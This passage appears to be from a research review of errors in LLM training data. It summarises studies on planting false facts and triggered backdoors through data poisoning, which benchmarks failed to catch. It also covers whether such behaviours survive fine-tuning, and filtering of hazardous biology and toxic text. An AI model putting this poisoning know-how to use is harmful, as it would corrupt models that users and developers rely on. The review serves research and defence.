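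Implanting a false fact in an existing model usually takes far more than 250 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting one typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that less plausible facts took more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 false facts had a belief rate of 8 per cent with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500. These counts come from further training on finished models, so they aren't directly comparable with the pretraining results.

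None of these experiments trains models from scratch with a fixed number of false statements while varying only the number of correct ones, which would be a cleaner test. Competition between false and correct statements clearly matters when existing models receive further training. It probably matters in pretraining too, but how much is unknown.

### Medical misinformation at 0.001 per cent

Alber and colleagues tested false medical claims in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation. They planted 2,000 articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent. Clinical reviewers assessed the models' output without knowing which model had written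 it.

This effect is much weaker than the gibberish after a trigger, although the planted text was more than twice as long. Competition from correct medical text could explain the difference, but the two experiments also measured different things. We can't tell from Alber and colleagues' result alone whether the count or the share mattered.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the altered models' scores on standard benchmarks were unchanged, and NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, says that the most popular open medical benchmarks failed to detect the altered models. Few of the many questions averaged into a benchmark score are likely to concern the planted claims.

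Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7 per cent. These figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm. In the database definition of an error, M(e) depends on a reference that plain text lacks. A knowledge graph supplies that reference, but it can only help with subjects it covers, and outdated entries would create new mistakes.

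### Survival through later training

Developers train a model further before they release it. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then use pairs of better and worse answers to teach it which to prefer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether planted behaviours survive both steps. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was planted:

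| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After later training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the text of its prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |
| Favouring a product or a false factual comparison | No | Persisted |

One of the false comparisons was that California is larger than Texas. The gibberish behaviour also persisted when Zhang and colleagues planted text amounting to only 0.001 per cent of the training data, but they did not test the other behaviours at such low levels. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, their results can't show whether the effect depends on the number of planted texts or on their share of the data.

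The triggers in Souly and colleagues' experiments were less durable. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and the alignment training they tried removed the planted behaviours. They still consider it an open question whether such behaviours would survive realistic later training.

Model size had opposite effects in the two newest pretraining experiments. Hu and colleagues found that their planted behaviour became stronger in larger models. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning left about 40 per cent of the planted preference in the smallest model but less than 15 per cent in the two largest. The results may differ because the behaviour Hu and colleagues planted depended on a trigger, while the preference in Graf and colleagues' experiment competed with ordinary text about the companies. The experiments also used different fine-tuning, which could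 be another reason.

Models can also learn false facts without a trigger. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight existing models on false statements about capital cities, with 1,000 statements per city. They trained matched control models on the same text with the true capitals. The models trained on falsehoods preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. But when a guessing game used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital, it picked the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models.

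For one model, Tian and Rizoiu also compared MMLU scores. The version trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 below its truthful control, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the false facts.

Further training on text that left out the affected countries did not remove the false answers. In one experiment, they increased from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the true facts worked better for direct questions, but not always for the game. After this correction, models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones preferred the right capital at least 96.4 per cent of the time, but won only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly below chance. Clean models with the same extra training won 88.4 per cent. When the earlier training had mixed false statements with true ones,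 the corrected models still won 82.7 per cent. The 10.8 per cent figure comes from three runs of one model, so it may not be typical.

A second test used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but police had reported legal action against 183 people and charges against 24 over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a developer searching the output for that number would have missed the other 8.

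## Missing records and the effects of filtering

Someone can check a false page against other sources, but a missing page leaves nothing to check. For this reason Bhadauria and colleagues need an extra function in their definition of missing rows. Their M(e) works only on elements that the database already holds, so they add M*(r), the set of everything in the real world that a table r ought to represent. Rows are missing when

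|M*(r) \ M(r)| > 0,

which means that at least one thing the table should cover isn't in it. In their example, a company buys a start-up that kept no training records. The new employees have no rows in the certificate table, so they get smaller bonuses. Every row in that table may be correct, and only a comparison with the staff list would reveal the gap.

Biased data need an outside reference too. The catalog treats data as biased when

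D(P_obs, P_exp) > θ,

where P_obs is the distribution found in the data, P_exp is the expected one, D measures the distance between them and θ is a threshold that someone has to choose. A company can take the expected share of contract staff from its payroll. Nobody has a list of all the pages a web corpus should contain, and the right mix of languages or subjects depends on what the model is for.

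Losing rows at random need not cause bias, because the proportions stay roughly the same, but it can delete rare facts. If a developer keeps a random tenth of all pages, a fact stated on 100 pages will almost certainly survive, one stated on ten pages has a 65 per cent chance, and one stated on a single page has a 10 per cent chance. Filters don't delete at random, so they can also change the proportions.

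Text can be missing because no crawler ever collected it or because a cleaning step removed it. If a cleaning step removed it, the developer can count the deleted pages and put them back. Many of these deletions are side effects of fixing another error. For example, a rule against very short pages can discard a museum's opening hours, and deduplication across crawls can delete the better pages from an old crawl.

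### How many documents a fact needs

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of quiz questions and counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. The counts are a rough measure of relevance, because only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

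People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, although they had the relevant text in front of them. This suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the C4 corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the original model couldn't answer those either.

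More crawling may not fill the gaps. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by number of relevant documents, the rankings for four large corpora correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so a subject that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

Later work found the same pattern in other languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. Individual facts are less predictable. The best simple rule for English, predicting a correct answer whenever a fact has at least 108 documents, was right 82 per cent of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were facts that met this threshold but that the model got wrong. In Greek, Korean and Chinese, nearly all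 the mistakes were facts that the model got right even though they were rare in that language. Liu and colleagues attribute many of these correct answers to transfer from English, which mostly helped with names.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and scored whether the references were real and relevant. They estimated each topic's presence in the training text from S, the number of works on it in a public index. For 16 models with known sizes, the best fit was

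score = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. According to this formula, having ten times as many works on a topic improves the score about as much as doubling the model's size. The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation.

The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. These two topics exaggerate the pattern for this model, because its scores across all 24 topics had almost no correlation with the number of works. Naming ten real references is also harder when only 32 exist.

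The strongest current models can usually give at least one correct answer about a rare fact, but their answers are often incomplete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts with more than one verified answer. The top three failed to give any correct answer only 2 to 3 per cent of the time. The best open model with more than a trillion parameters gave a complete answer to 52 per cent of the questions, while open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5 per cent.

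### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed biology that might help someone build a weapon from the training data, to test whether this would keep a model ignorant of it. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on this biology and kept 6,178 of those terms. Their strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two of them. A milder version sent such documents to a classifier, which decided whether to delete them.

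The strict filter deleted 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main corpus. In tests on labelled documents, its list of terms caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it caught were hazardous. The list includes words like "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which also appear in harmless documents. Hazardous documents are much rarer on the web than in the test sets, so the share of harmless deletions there must be higher. When the classifier deleted only documents that it scored above 0.5 for hazard, it removed 0.94 per cent of the corpus. If that is close to the true amount of hazardous text, roughly eight in nine of the strict filter's deletions were unnecessary.

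O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more science and exam-style text. The filtered models read a little of their text twice so that every model saw the same number of tokens. The hazard questions come from a public test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons:

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | Average of four general benchmarks |
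| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filtered models were at chance when they couldn't compare the answer options. Their higher scores with the options shown may come partly from clues in the wording. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, even though the researchers had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

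Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The apparent gain in two rows comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and may be due to chance. The score on MMLU, which includes biology, fell by 1.7 points with the strict filter in both phases.

A comparison with a model that had a safeguard added after training is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked the hazardous knowledge. The safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the safeguard, but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge. The filtered models also resisted most attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text. O'Brien and colleagues say this is not a very large amount of training, and that an attacker's main difficulty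 may be getting good text.

The filtered models could still use facts they hadn't learned in training when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the right abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can search the web. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, but every combination of defences failed when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

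The same team also replaced the deleted facts with false biology. This had no clear benefit over deletion and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazard questions, perhaps because even false text made the models more familiar with the subject.

### Deleting tokens instead of documents

Deleting a document because of a few words also deletes everything else in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared this with deleting only the words themselves, which in database terms creates missing values instead of missing rows. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's capability in biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which they replaced with a placeholder and left out of the loss.

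Deleting tokens raised the loss on biology less than deleting documents did, for the same rise in loss on medical text. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, either method brought scores on two medical exams close to what guessing would give. Deleting tokens slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on scores in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest models, it would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's compute to match document filtering and 1/7,000 to match token filtering. The second figure must be an extrapolation, because even their smallest model used about 1/900 of the largest one's compute. The finding that filtering had a greater effect in larger models is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

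Some developers want a model to recognise dangerous questions even if it can't answer them. After brief training to refuse health questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models seem to recognise medicine as unfamiliar, but filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine.

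Two other methods keep the text in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that concentrates knowledge of a subject in certain parameters. The developer can later delete these to get a second version of the model with less knowledge of the subject. The paper's tests removed knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles, not dangerous knowledge. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model learns to give hazardous answers only after a special token, which users can't enter, and to refuse otherwise. The token resembles the label that helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models learn useful biographies.

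### Toxic text

Filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Insults and threats are a good test of this, because a model can produce them without specialist knowledge.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports 2023 experiments on the toxicity filters developers usually use. The researchers scored each document with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, and removed documents that scored above various thresholds. Models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the remaining text produced less toxic output, but they were worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in general, even after further training on each task. Filtering for quality raised both general performance and toxic output. Toxic documents tended to have higher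 quality scores than non-toxic ones, and books were among both the most toxic and the best-written sources.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and increasing amounts of 4chan text, up to a quarter of the total, with two seeds per mixture. More 4chan text made the models better at detecting toxicity but also more toxic.

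Li and colleagues then suppressed the toxicity by shifting the models' internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. After this correction, models trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on C4 alone. With the strongest correction, toxicity was lowest at an intermediate share of 4chan text and rose at higher shares. The researchers argue that a model with more examples forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which is easier to adjust without disturbing other abilities. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the models had trained on 4chan text. The difference is small, however, and the 4chan models also trained on more text overall.

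These results seem to contradict the biology experiments, where deleting text made a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so deleting those removes the knowledge, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise from many kinds of text. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained without toxic documents has still seen their words in other contexts, so it can't recognise toxicity by unfamiliar vocabulary. Both explanations fit the results, but neither paper tests them in one experiment that removes knowledge and toxicity from the same corpus.

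Whether a 4chan post is an error depends on the model's purpose and later training. The post is irrelevant data for a model that will write children's stories and be released straight after pretraining. But a developer building a moderation tool needs such posts, so deleting them would create missing records. This is the old standard of fitness for use, except that the developer has to judge fitness before knowing all the model's uses.

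### Which people and languages lose text

Filters against harmful text also remove some groups' text more than others'. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, found the names of people in them and looked up each person's gender and origin. They then ran seven filters and counted the mentions that each one removed:

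| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned words, mostly sexual | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Banned words, mostly hateful | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier used for The Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
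| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

"Post-colonial" here also covers some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. In most cases, the filters against harmful text removed women's names at higher rates than men's. Among Western women, they removed the names of pornographic actors most often, so the imbalance partly reflects what the filters were meant to delete.

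The effect on the whole corpus is small. Women account for 21.5 per cent of the mentions before filtering and 21.2 per cent after filtering with the word list that had the largest effect. Most of the imbalance existed before filtering, and some of it may come from the reference data, which covers more men than women. The two quality filters removed men's names at higher rates, but they are poor substitutes for a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia-based one kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful. This fits the rise in toxic output after quality filtering in the 2023 experiments.

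Stranisci and Hardmeier also cite earlier findings that the filtering of C4 was associated with a loss of terms for vulnerable groups, and that language filters can exclude people who write in non-standard varieties of English. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and personal data among the material its developers removed but, like OpenAI's public summary, gives no amounts for this filtering, so outsiders can't repeat such checks.

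The evidence on groups and dialects concerns only the data, since Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models. The evidence on languages also covers models' answers. Liu and colleagues' model recalled facts less often when there were fewer documents about them in a language. Nobody deleted text in that study, but the deletion experiment on C4 makes a causal link plausible. The direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained new models after changing the relevant documents, hazardous biology, medicine, toxic text or text rejected by quality filters in the corpus.

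The formula for academic references can roughly estimate how the uneven removal might affect recall. Losing 4.2 per cent of the text on a topic would lower a mid-range score by about 0.002, and losing 44.6 per cent would lower it by about 0.03. Both drops are small because recall depends on the logarithm of the amount of text. But an average loss of 4.2 per cent could include people who lose nearly all their pages, and the formula does not cover how a model describes people whose remaining pages are all of one kind.
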